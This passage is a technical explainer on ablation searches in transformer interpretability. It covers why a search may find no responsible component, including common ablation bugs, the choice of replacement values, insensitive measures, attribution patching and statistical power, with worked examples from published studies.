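# When an ablation search finds no responsible component: distributed computation or a weak search?

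## What an ablation search is and what a null result can mean

Ablation is a method for finding which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. A researcher removes one part, usually by overwriting its output with zero or some other uninformative value, then runs the network again and measures how much the behaviour degrades. An ablation search repeats this for every part. Sometimes removing one part has a clearly larger effect than removing any other. Quite often, though, the researcher makes several hundred removals and none of them changes the measurement much. Many researchers then conclude that the behaviour is "distributed", meaning that many parts produce it together and no single one is responsible.

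The conclusion that the computation is distributed may be correct. But a search can also find nothing because the ablation code has a bug, the measurement is too coarse, or nobody tested the responsible component. People who want to delete or monitor a harmful behaviour need to know where the model computes it. If they hear that it is distributed, they have good reason to stop looking, even if the behaviour is in fact computed in one place and a better search could find it.

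### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between tokens, for example from a name at the start of a sentence to a word at the end. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately, using many simple units called neurons. A component is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a neuron.

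Components do not pass their outputs directly to one another. They read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that although programmers usually write a layer's heads as one big matrix operation, the result is identical to running each head on its own and summing the outputs. If one ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, then:

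final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The model turns this final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

Ablation is convenient because each head adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one term in the sum and let the rest of the computation run. But heads in later layers read from the stream, so removing an early head changes their input and may change their output. The effect of removing several heads together therefore need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

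### The search as a procedure

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote down a workflow that several earlier studies had followed without naming it, and *MechRL* (2026) still describes the field's practice in the same terms. One of their examples concerns GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", it continues with a number above 17. The measure is the probability of the continuations that make sense minus the probability of those that don't. Boiled down to its simplest form, where the researcher removes one component at a time, the search goes like this:

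1. Choose a behaviour and collect prompts that bring it out.
2. Choose a measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour.
3. Choose which kind of component to test, for instance attention heads.
4. Ablate each component in turn on every prompt, and record how far the measure falls.
5. Average the falls over the prompts. This average is the component's effect.
6. Compare each effect with a threshold, and count the component as responsible if it passes.

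Written as a formula, with M for the measure, x for a prompt and c for the component:

effect of c = average over x of [ M(x) − M(x with c ablated) ]

A null result is a search in which no component's effect passes the threshold. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that searching a model with L layers and H heads per layer takes L × H separate evaluations, so 36 layers of 32 heads would require 1,152 passes over the prompts.

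Every step involves a choice, and the choice of threshold in the last step is especially easy to overlook. Effects vary in size, but the threshold divides components into causes and non-causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, criticizes researchers for often choosing this threshold arbitrarily. With a different threshold, the same measurements could have produced a list of responsible heads instead of a null result.

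### Three invented models

We can know the right answer in advance only with made-up models, so suppose there are three, each with 1,152 attention heads. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) gives the same count for Qwen3-8B, an open language model.

The measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, in nats. With the behaviour intact, the difference is 4 nats in all three models, so the right answer is about 55 times as probable as the wrong one (e⁴ ≈ 55). When the behaviour is gone, the difference is 0 and the two answers are equally likely.

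In case A, one head contributes all 4 nats. In case B, forty heads contribute 0.1 nats each. In case C, either of two heads can produce the full 4 nats by itself.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that carry the behaviour | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| Effect of ablating one of them (nats) | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum of all 1,152 single-head effects (nats) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating half of the carriers together (nats) | n/a | 2 | 0 |
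| Effect of ablating all the carriers together (nats) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Outcome with a threshold of 0.5 nats | one head found | null result | null result |

Removing one head in case B lowers the odds in favour of the right answer from about 55 to 1 to about 49 to 1. If the model could choose only between those two answers, the probability of the right one would fall from 98.2% to 98.0%. In case C, removing any single head changes nothing. The behaviour disappears only under joint ablation (ablating several components at once), which a head-by-head search does not include.

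Case C can occur even though heads simply add their outputs to the stream. Removing one of two heads that write the same signal halves that signal, but a later component may respond almost as strongly to one head as to both, so removing one head has little effect. Mueller compares this to a standard puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and each throw would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the event would not have happened, neither rock broke the bottle, because it would still have broken if either rock were missing. Single-component ablation applies the same test, so it can miss components that are each enough to produce the effect.

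Case C, in which several components are active at once and each is sufficient, is best treated as a limiting case. Mueller argued that redundancy in general is very common in trained networks, but conceded that nobody had yet shown this pure form in a large language model. Real redundancy is probably partial, with single-head effects that are small rather than zero, so a list of those effects would look a lot like case B.

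### Two meanings of "distributed"

A paper could call both case B and case C "distributed", but they are different claims about the model. Case B is additively distributed, meaning that many components make small, separate contributions that add up to the whole. Case C is redundant because its components can substitute for one another.

The two claims lead to different predictions. In case B, a search with a threshold of 0.05 nats and enough prompts to measure effects that small would find all forty heads, but no threshold above zero would reveal the pair in case C. Ablating twenty of the forty heads in case B halves the behaviour, while ablating one of the two in case C leaves it unchanged. The difference also matters in practice, because an engineer could switch off the behaviour in case C by ablating only two heads. Most people would not expect that of a behaviour described as distributed.

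In real models, the effects of separate ablations can also add up to more than the effect of a joint ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Separate experiments removed the five heads in each model that, on repeated random text, paid the most attention to the token that had come next the first time, a larger group of related heads without those five, and the whole group. In the four models where removing the five heads alone mattered, the two partial effects summed to well over the effect of removing the whole group. This could happen if the heads form a chain, in which one head prepares information that another needs. Removing either head would then destroy the behaviour, so a behaviour worth 4 nats would show single effects that total 8. A sum of single effects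 therefore can't settle the matter without a joint ablation for comparison.

Published papers do not always distinguish these meanings. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) describes ablating the six heads that a scoring method had ranked as dominant in a detection task. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell by only 0.014, and the paper attributes this to compensatory mechanisms and a distributed representation. These are two different explanations, and the experiment does not favor either one. The result is equally consistent with the scoring method having picked the wrong six heads.

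A study of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, has better evidence but a similar problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that removing all 18 heads in the most predictive layer left performance exactly at baseline, whereas removing 20 random heads lowered it. That drop shows that this ablation method could detect an effect. The paper labels the pattern "distributed redundancy", but it also suggests that the computation happens outside the attention patterns, in another pathway of the model, which would be a claim about location.

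Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, come closer to showing actual redundancy. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users against the facts, and worked with directions (patterns of activity across a whole vector) rather than heads. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for the flattering type of sycophancy. Removing such directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. Case C predicts this pattern, in which directions are sufficient to produce the behaviour but not necessary for it. The result is much stronger evidence of redundancy than a null result alone, though it isn't conclusive, because adding directions might produce the behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use.

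The practice of calling a component redundant because removing it does little goes back to the first systematic ablations of attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model and in the language model BERT. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence in the translation model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those improved the translations. They called a head redundant, given the rest of the model, whenever performance without it was comparable, so every null result counted as a finding of redundancy by definition.

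A later, more informative experiment in the same paper removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important. Removing about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT did not noticeably reduce performance, but removing more reduced it sharply. Many heads that could be removed individually therefore could not all be removed together. The study also measured overall performance on a task, an average that can easily hide the effect of removing a head that matters a great deal for one narrow behaviour.

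### Other explanations of a null result

Additive distribution and redundancy are two of at least eight explanations for a null result. Several of the others can produce a null result even in case A, where a single head does the whole computation.

| Explanation | How it leaves the search empty |
|---|---|
| Additive distribution | Forty heads carry 0.1 nats each, and every one falls below the threshold. |
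| Redundancy | Either of two heads is enough, so removing one costs nothing. |
| Self-repair | One head carries all 4 nats, but after its removal other components change their contributions and restore 3.7. |
| Faulty ablation or measure | The code removes something other than the intended head, or the measure has no room to fall. |
| Untested components | The search covers 96 heads, and the responsible one is among the other 1,056. |
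| Too few prompts | The effect varies so much between prompts that noise swamps its average. |
| High threshold | A head with an effect of 0.4 nats misses a cutoff of 0.5. |
| Wrong unit | The behaviour depends on neurons in the MLP blocks, or on a direction that no single head controls. |

Only additive distribution and redundancy make the behaviour distributed in either of the senses above. Self-repair is also a fact about the model, but it is compatible with one head normally producing the behaviour alone. A null result caused by a faulty ablation, a gap in the search, a shortage of prompts or a high threshold is not evidence about how the model computes the behaviour. Until a researcher has dealt with these problems, the accurate description is "not found", ideally with a statement of what the search could have found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026)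 reports, for one of its own negative results, the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

Both explanations can also be true at once. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a search for the heads behind induction in Pythia 410M, a small open model. Ablating the six top-ranked heads cut accuracy by 43%, and ablating a revised selection cut it by 77%. Someone who stopped there might have attributed the remaining accuracy to computation spread across the network. A screen of all 384 heads then found eleven that reduced accuracy to zero when ablated together. Accuracy on this test was only 3.7% before ablation, so the percentages rest on a small share of correct answers. Still, it appears that the early selections missed heads that mattered and that the behaviour was spread over more heads than in the smaller model used for comparison.

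Among the eight, a broken ablation or measure should be checked first, because every other check relies on the numbers it produces. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found such a fault in existing code, which was meant to zero one head but instead removed a mixture of contributions from all the heads in its layer.

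## Checking that the ablation and the measurement work

A layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads write, but most programs never compute the heads' contributions separately. Each head produces a short vector, and the program joins these vectors end to end. One large matrix, the output projection, then converts the joined vector into the layer's addition to the residual stream. The code that Huang audited zeroed a slice of the converted vector, when it should have zeroed a slice of the joined vector.

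### Where to apply the ablation

Take a layer with n heads, and call their short vectors z₁ to zₙ and the output projection W. As *Rethinking Value and Output Matrices in Multi-Head Attention* (2025) explains, W is really several smaller matrices joined together, one per head. Multiplying the joined vector by W therefore gives the same result as multiplying each head's vector by its own matrix and adding up the results:

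(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) × W = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₙWₙ

Setting z₁ to zero before the multiplication removes z₁W₁, which is head 1's exact contribution to the output. After the multiplication, every entry of the output is a sum with one term from each head, so no slice belongs to head 1 alone. Zeroing some of the entries would remove every head's terms from those entries and leave head 1's terms in the rest.

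Suppose a layer has two heads and the residual stream is two numbers wide. Head 1 writes (3, 6) and head 2 writes (4, −1), so the layer's output is (7, 5). Removing head 1 should leave (4, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the output leaves (0, 5), which still contains the 6 from head 1 and has lost the 4 from head 2.

The faulty version runs without an error message because the projection's input and output are the same size. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has twelve heads with 64 numbers each, which makes 768, and the residual stream is also 768 numbers wide, so either one can be split into twelve slices of 64.

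This bug can make a concentrated behaviour look distributed. In case A, one head contributes all 4 nats, and its layer has 32 heads. Suppose the head's signal is spread evenly over the entries of the stream and the measure falls in proportion to the signal lost. Each of the 32 faulty ablations in that layer then removes 1/32 of the signal, so each head appears to have an effect of 0.125 nats. None passes a threshold of 0.5, and the effects add up to 4, so the result looks like case B.

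Huang measured how much the placement matters in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, using a copying task. The prompt gave four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the faulty and correct ablations on the log-probability of that word were almost uncorrelated (0.057). The five heads with the largest effects under each version did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

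The two versions disagreed by 0.067 nats for the average head. Huang calls this comparable to the effect of the most important heads, which seems too strong, since it is about a sixth of that effect. But it is more than twice the average effect of a random head.

Even when the ablation is correct, the top heads may reflect only noise, because the largest of 144 noisy numbers will always look large. Huang therefore chose the top five heads using half of the 200 prompts and measured their effects on the other half, where they averaged 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 in 1,000 random draws of five heads and 0.051 in 1,000 draws from the same layers as the chosen five. No draw of either kind matched the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was also almost identical in the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

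So these five heads matter for copying, but perhaps no more than they matter for other tasks. The same ablations lowered the log-probability of the right answer to simple sums by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random draws gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). When Huang ran the experiment again with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). DistilGPT2 gave a much clearer difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001), so the doubt concerns only GPT-2 Small.

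Another reason for doubt is that four of the five heads are in the first two layers. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) classified the heads of the same model and found its induction heads, which do this kind of copying, in layers 5 to 11. Every later component uses the output of the first layers, so zeroing an early head may damage many abilities at once.

Other mistakes are just as easy to miss. Some newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values, and code that reads the wrong head count will cut slices of the wrong width. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids this by computing the width from the projection's actual input and the number of attention heads. In some versions of the Transformers library, the option for switching off heads has no effect unless the user loads the model with one particular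 implementation of attention. Without that implementation, a search that relied on this option would find an effect of exactly zero for every head. Such a result suggests that the ablation did not run, because a real ablation nearly always changes at least the later decimal places.

Custom attention code can also damage the model before any ablation. Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends* warns that registering a custom attention function without a matching mask function can silently drop the causal mask, letting the model see later tokens. The baseline would then be wrong too, and the researcher would be searching an altered model instead of the original.

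### What to put in the head's place

The value that replaces a head's output can decide whether the head seems to matter. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into two parts:

output on prompt x = average output + deviation on x

Zero ablation removes both the average of a head's output and the deviation from it. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes the deviation. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt, which keeps the average but replaces the right deviation with a wrong one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation, which inserts a constant found by gradient descent to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

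Their argument for it begins with two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to study, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model relies on one head to tell two inputs apart, each with its own correct label. If the head's information is deleted, a well-calibrated model gives each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the head's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

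Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation each delete all the information the head carried about the particular prompt, so any difference in damage between them must come from the replacement values. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation does no more damage on average than the other three. It uses the least harmful constant, and any replacement value that does not depend on the prompt does at least as much harm on average.

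| Ablation | What remains of the head | How it can create an effect | How it can hide an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Later components receive an input unlike any they met in training. | The average output worked against the right answer, so losing it offsets the damage. |
| Mean | The average output | An average of typical outputs may itself be untypical. | Every prompt in the average shows the behaviour, so the average contains it. |
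| Resample | The average, plus a deviation from another prompt | The model acts on information about the wrong prompt. | The other prompt calls for the same behaviour. |
| Optimal | A constant that best preserves the predictions | Some spoofing may remain if no value is neutral. | The constant can supply a behaviour that is the same on every prompt. |

Li and Janson found large differences between the methods when they compared them on 156 components of GPT-2 Small (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks). The task was indirect object identification. For example, after reading that Mary and John went to the store and that Mary gave the apple to someone, the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation, 18% of the effect under resample ablation and 33% of the effect under mean ablation. A threshold that makes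 sense for one type of ablation can therefore be far too high or too low for another.

They also compared these methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names. This inserts little that conflicts with the rest of the sentence, but it needs matched pairs of prompts, which researchers can't construct for every behaviour. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components correlated most strongly with counterfactual ablation's, at 0.907, and zero ablation's correlated least, at 0.590.

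There is still a case for zero ablation. Park and colleagues wanted to know how a model reasons when a group of heads stops working completely, and zeroing the heads tests that fairly directly. They also found mean ablation uninformative in a pilot, because removing five supposed reasoning heads lowered the score on a set of competition maths problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five other heads. But when they zeroed a handful of heads associated with trivia questions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its score fell to zero on all four of their reasoning benchmarks, which looks more like the result of breaking the model than evidence about how it reasons.

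Zeroing a head might break the model because later layers have adapted to the head's usual output, including the part that never changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs small examples in which an unnatural value activates a pathway that the network does not normally use, and the result still appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds such pathways to a real model so that methods for detecting misleading interventions can be scored against a known answer.

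The choice of ablation can reverse a conclusion. Balogh ablated four induction heads in GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. On sentences with a repeated word, zero ablation raised perplexity by 151.5%, while mean ablation raised it by 1.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Zero ablation raised perplexity even more, by 212.2%, on sentences without a repeated word, where an induction head should have little to copy. The large effect of zero ablation was therefore probably due to general disruption of the model.

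In 2026 an independent researcher nearly published a finding that depended on the same choice. The researcher was studying Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature in its twelfth layer (a direction in the model's activity, found with a tool called a sparse autoencoder) responds when a word appears for the second time. Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, and the researcher drafted a write-up saying that one head drove the feature. Mean-ablating the same head instead raised the activity by 7%, and mean-ablating any single head in the layer changed it by at most about 14%.

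Zero ablation may have produced a false effect, but mean ablation could also have hidden a real one. The researcher computed the average over the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes roughly the same signal whenever a token repeats, the average contains that signal, and mean ablation restores it. An average over text without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. The placement of the hook (the function that changes values while the model runs) needs checking first, because the code printed with the result attaches it to the output of the whole attention module, which is where Huang found the fault.

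The same problem could affect a search for the components behind refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Suppose one head writes an identical "refuse" signal on every harmful prompt. Mean ablation over harmful prompts would replace the head's output with the same signal, so the measured effect would be zero. If half of the prompts in the average were harmless, half of the signal would remain. In case A, that would reduce the effect from 4 nats to 2, again assuming that the measure falls in proportion. Mean ablation would remove the signal completely only if all the prompts in the average were harmless.

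Two smaller details can also matter. Li and Janson do not ablate a head's output at the padding token that begins every prompt, because that token carries no information about the prompt and heads often attend to it when no other token is relevant. They also pool the later positions, because only their longest prompts reach the last ones, and an average taken there would reveal which prompt it came from.

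The methods don't always disagree, and the type of ablation hardly matters when effects are as large and selective as those reported in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Removing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance on GSM8K by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. On arithmetic the falls were 60.2% and 55.4%, and on general tasks both were 1.0%. Removing five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by about 6%.

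Zero ablation tends to exaggerate effects, so a null result under it is probably not due to the choice of ablation. A null result under mean, resample or optimal ablation is weaker evidence until the researcher has shown that the replacement value does not already contain what the behaviour needs.

### When the measure cannot move

A search can remove the responsible head and still record no effect if the model's accuracy is at its floor or near its ceiling. At the floor, the model already gets every question wrong, so its accuracy cannot fall any further. Near the ceiling, accuracy can fall, but only if the damage is large enough to change the model's first choice.

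Both appeared in Huang's experiment. GPT-2 Small got 0% of the sums right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44 nats, or roughly 1 in 1,700, which could still fall. On the copying task, the right word was the model's first choice 99.5% of the time, but its average log-probability was −0.83, a probability of about 44%. Subtracting 0.412 nats, the average effect of the top five heads, lowers the probability to about 29%. That can easily still be the highest of any word, in which case accuracy doesn't change.

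Case B, in which forty heads contribute 0.1 nats each, is a more extreme example. If all prompts behave alike, accuracy would stay at 100% until a researcher removed the last head. With 39 heads removed, the model would still give the right answer a probability of 52.5%, against 47.5% for the wrong one.

A continuous measure is better, but log-probability also has a ceiling, at zero. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, even a sizeable loss of evidence barely changes its log-probability. In case B, if the model can choose only between the two answers, removing one head lowers the log-probability of the right one by about 0.002 nats, while the logit difference falls by 0.1. Huang avoided this problem because the model was far from certain on the copying task. On an easier task, the logit difference would be safer.

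Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a real case in which accuracy missed almost all of an ablation's effect. Xu studied OLMoE, an open model that uses only part of its network for each token, and the task was again to name the person who receives something. Earlier research on GPT-2 Small had identified "S-Inhibition" heads, which lower the score of the name that appears twice so that the model picks the other name. Xu selected five heads in OLMoE with the same attention pattern and mean-ablated them together.

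| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Right name is the model's first choice | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| Logit difference between the names (nats) | 3.95 | 0.95 |
| Odds implied by that difference | about 52 to 1 | about 2.6 to 1 |

The ablation raised accuracy slightly but removed about three quarters of the model's preference for the right name. Accuracy was already a poor measure before the ablation. The right name outranked the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% the model's top prediction was neither name but something else, such as a function word or punctuation. Accuracy therefore depended partly on how the names ranked against words unrelated to the task. It was also noisy. Removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 10.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 13.5.

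Something similar happened in OLMo 1B, a related model, on a task about which year can follow another. Ablating five selected heads lowered the logit difference by 1.98 from about 5. Accuracy started near its ceiling, at 99.6%, and fell by only 0.6 points.

Xu suggests that this pattern reflects a distributed and redundant design, in which removing the main heads weakens an ability without destroying it. The OLMoE results support a different reading at least as well. If five heads account for 3 of the 3.95 nats, the preference between the names is fairly concentrated, and the model still ranks the right name higher because the remaining 0.95 is above zero. If other heads could fully compensate for these five, the difference should have stayed near 3.95. The published comparison with ten random draws covers only accuracy, so it is hard to judge how much the difference would have fallen if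 other heads in those layers had been removed instead.

The logit difference can also miss an ablation's effect. It compares only two answers, so an ablation that makes the model continue with a comma could leave it unchanged. Li and Janson instead measure how far the whole set of predictions moves from the original, which detects any change but also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour. Xu's advice to report both accuracy and the logit difference is sensible, and requires no extra runs because both come from the same one.

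Benchmarks with few questions are also coarse. When Park and colleagues zeroed the reasoning heads of their smaller model, its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with thirty problems, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. That drop is equivalent to one problem.

### A short checklist

These checks take little time compared with a full search, and a null result is hard to interpret without them.

1. **Test the hook.** Replace a head's output with itself and confirm that the predictions match those of the untouched model. Then zero one head. Its slice of the projection's input should be zero, every other slice should be the same as before, and removing the hook should restore the original output exactly. Huang runs automatic tests of the zeroing and the restoration before each experiment.

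2. **Remove a whole layer.** Ablate all the heads in one layer, then in another, and see whether the measure falls well past the threshold. Trying a single layer is not enough: in the Geneformer study, removing every head in the most predictive layer changed nothing, even though the method could detect effects elsewhere. If no layer makes a difference, ablate all the attention heads at once. If the measure still does not move, the likely causes are that the ablation is not reaching the model, the measure is stuck at a floor or ceiling, or the behaviour does not depend on attention heads. A large fall proves only that the measure can register large damage, since a model without a whole layer may fail at almost anything.

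3. **Repeat the search with a second type of ablation.** Zero and mean ablation make a good pair because they treat the head's average output differently. Compute the mean over prompts that do not show the behaviour, or at least over a mixture. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which repeated with zero ablation the tests of a selected group of heads that the main experiments had run with mean ablation. The selected heads still mattered under zero ablation, but a companion test, which kept only those heads and zeroed the rest, gave more variable results. If the two types disagree about a head, report both effects and try a third replacement, such as the head's output on a closely matched prompt.

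## Working out which components and effects the search could have detected

Even when the ablation and the measure both work, a search can miss the head that produces the behaviour. Perhaps nobody ablated that head, or its effect was too small to distinguish from the variation between prompts. The chance that a search flags a responsible head is the product of two probabilities:

chance of flagging the head = chance of testing it × chance that it passes once tested

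A search's audit power is the probability that it tests the responsible component, multiplied by the probability that the test would detect that component. If a researcher tests a random half of the heads, and the test would detect the responsible head 80% of the time when it is included, the audit power is 40%. A null result is then more likely than not, even if one head is solely responsible for the behavior.

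### How much of the network the search covered

Ablating every component takes a long time in a large model, so many researchers rank all the heads by a score that is quick to compute and ablate only the top few. The search then cannot detect a head ranked below the cutoff, however large its effect.

*How Alignment Routes* illustrates how low an important head can rank. The study looked for the heads in Qwen3-8B that turn the recognition of a politically sensitive prompt into a refusal. It first scored all 1,152 heads by output attribution, which measures how far the vector that a head adds to the residual stream, taken alone, favours refusal words over an ordinary answer. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. The study later identified it as the best candidate for the head that triggers the refusal.

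The low rank makes sense because output attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. If an early head sends a signal to later heads, and those heads write the refusal, the method attributes nearly all of the effect to the later heads.

A second test, which weakened one direction in a head's activity, ranked head 17 sixth. The top ten heads from that test went into the decisive experiment, which swapped a head's activity between a sensitive prompt and a harmless match. Head 17 had the strongest combined result of the ten. Replacing its activity on the sensitive prompt with its activity on the harmless one closed 1.1% of the measured gap between the two prompts, and the opposite swap reproduced 0.3% of it. These effects are small, but none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data produced a combined result as strong.

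A search that ablated only the top 100 heads by output attribution would not have tested head 17. The study also left 1,142 heads out of its last step, the swap, so a stronger trigger could still be among them.

The search for induction heads in Pythia 410M had a similar problem, and ablating its first two selections of heads cut accuracy by only 43% and 77%. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* took the first selection from a ranking based on how varied each head's output was across inputs, and most of the six heads selected attend to the current or previous token. The study finally removed all the accuracy by ablating eleven heads, which it found by checking every head for the attention pattern typical of induction. Eight of those eleven were outside the top 30 of the first ranking. One head halved accuracy when ablated alone, but the study had classified it by its stronger tendency to attend to the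 first token. Ablating every head in the model one at a time would probably have found this head immediately.

The percentages are less precise than they look because they rest on few right answers. The baseline was only about 74 right answers on 2,000 sequences, and the three selections left about 42, 17 and none. Accuracy this low can also change erratically when heads are removed. In Pythia 1B, a related model with a baseline of 4.05%, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy to 36%, and removing eight other random sets gave values from 0.65% to 28.3%.

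Checking every head for a pattern can miss relevant heads too, because it finds only those that behave as the researcher expects. In Pythia 1B, ablating eight heads that attend to the previous token also reduced induction accuracy to zero, but none of the eight was among the heads selected for the induction pattern.

### Cheap estimates of every effect

Attribution patching is a more ambitious cheap score. It estimates what would happen if the researcher replaced each component's output, without replacing anything. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which is how steeply the measure changes as each component's output changes. Then:

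estimated effect = gradient × intended change in the component's output

The estimate is accurate if the gradient stays the same over the whole change. Suppose the head in case A writes a signal of strength 2, and a later component responds fully to any signal above 1. Weakening the signal slightly makes no difference, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. Removing the signal completely worsens performance by 4 nats. A search that used this estimate to choose which heads to ablate would rank the only responsible head last.

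*AtP* (2024) found two kinds of failure that produce such false negatives. In the first, a head's attention is already saturated, so a small change in its inputs has little effect even if a large change would matter. In the second, a component's positive effects along some routes nearly cancel its negative effects along others in the estimate. It proposes recomputing the attention step exactly to address the first, and dropping random parts of the backward pass to disrupt the cancellation in the second.

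Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and little comes from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the local curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting for local curvature alone made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang therefore compute a reliability score by dividing the largest neglected error term by the estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

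The score treats an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, so it would flag the saturated head in the example. But the basic correction would not fix that head's estimate, because the response is flat at the starting point and so its curvature there is also zero. A version that recalculates the slope at several points along the way would recover most of the effect.

Researchers often check attribution patching by ablating the components with the largest estimates. This can expose overestimated effects but cannot reveal a head that the estimate missed. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a large estimated effect does not imply a large error. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. They use part of their compute budget to measure a sample that includes low-ranked components, then use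 the errors found there to correct the estimates they did not check. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% with the same amount of compute. However, a general correction of this kind could easily leave one badly misjudged head at the same rank.

*AtP* bounds what a ranking missed by setting aside the top components and patching random subsets of the rest. If each subset contains a random half of the remaining heads, the chance that ten subsets all leave out a particular head is about one in a thousand. If none of the ten changes the measure much, a large missed effect is unlikely, unless other heads in the same subsets happened to offset it. The replacement values should come from closely matched prompts, since zeroing half of a model's heads would ruin the model.

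For attention heads, it is often simplest to skip the ranking and ablate every head. Ablating each of 1,152 heads on 100 short prompts takes 115,200 runs, which is manageable for a model of this size. Ranking is hard to avoid for neurons, since a large model can have tens of thousands per layer, and for combinations. A search that ablates heads one at a time tests none of the 662,976 possible pairs, so it cannot find case C.

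### How small an effect the search could detect

A search that tests the right head can still miss it if the head's effect doesn't stand out from the noise. The effect is an average over prompts, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the falls on individual prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. In a conventional test at the 5% level, an effect is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

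A head whose true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With SD for the standard deviation and n for the number of prompts:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD / √n = 2.8 × SD / √n

This formula is for a single test. In a search over 1,152 heads, a 5% level would flag about 58 heads even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each head must pass at a level of about 0.0043%. The cutoff rises from 1.96 to 4.09 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to about 4.9 standard errors. Less strict corrections, such as those that control the false discovery rate, give a minimum detectable effect between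 those two values.

We can apply this to case B, where forty heads contribute 0.1 nats each. We assume that a head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and that the search counts every head that passes the corrected test, with no further threshold.

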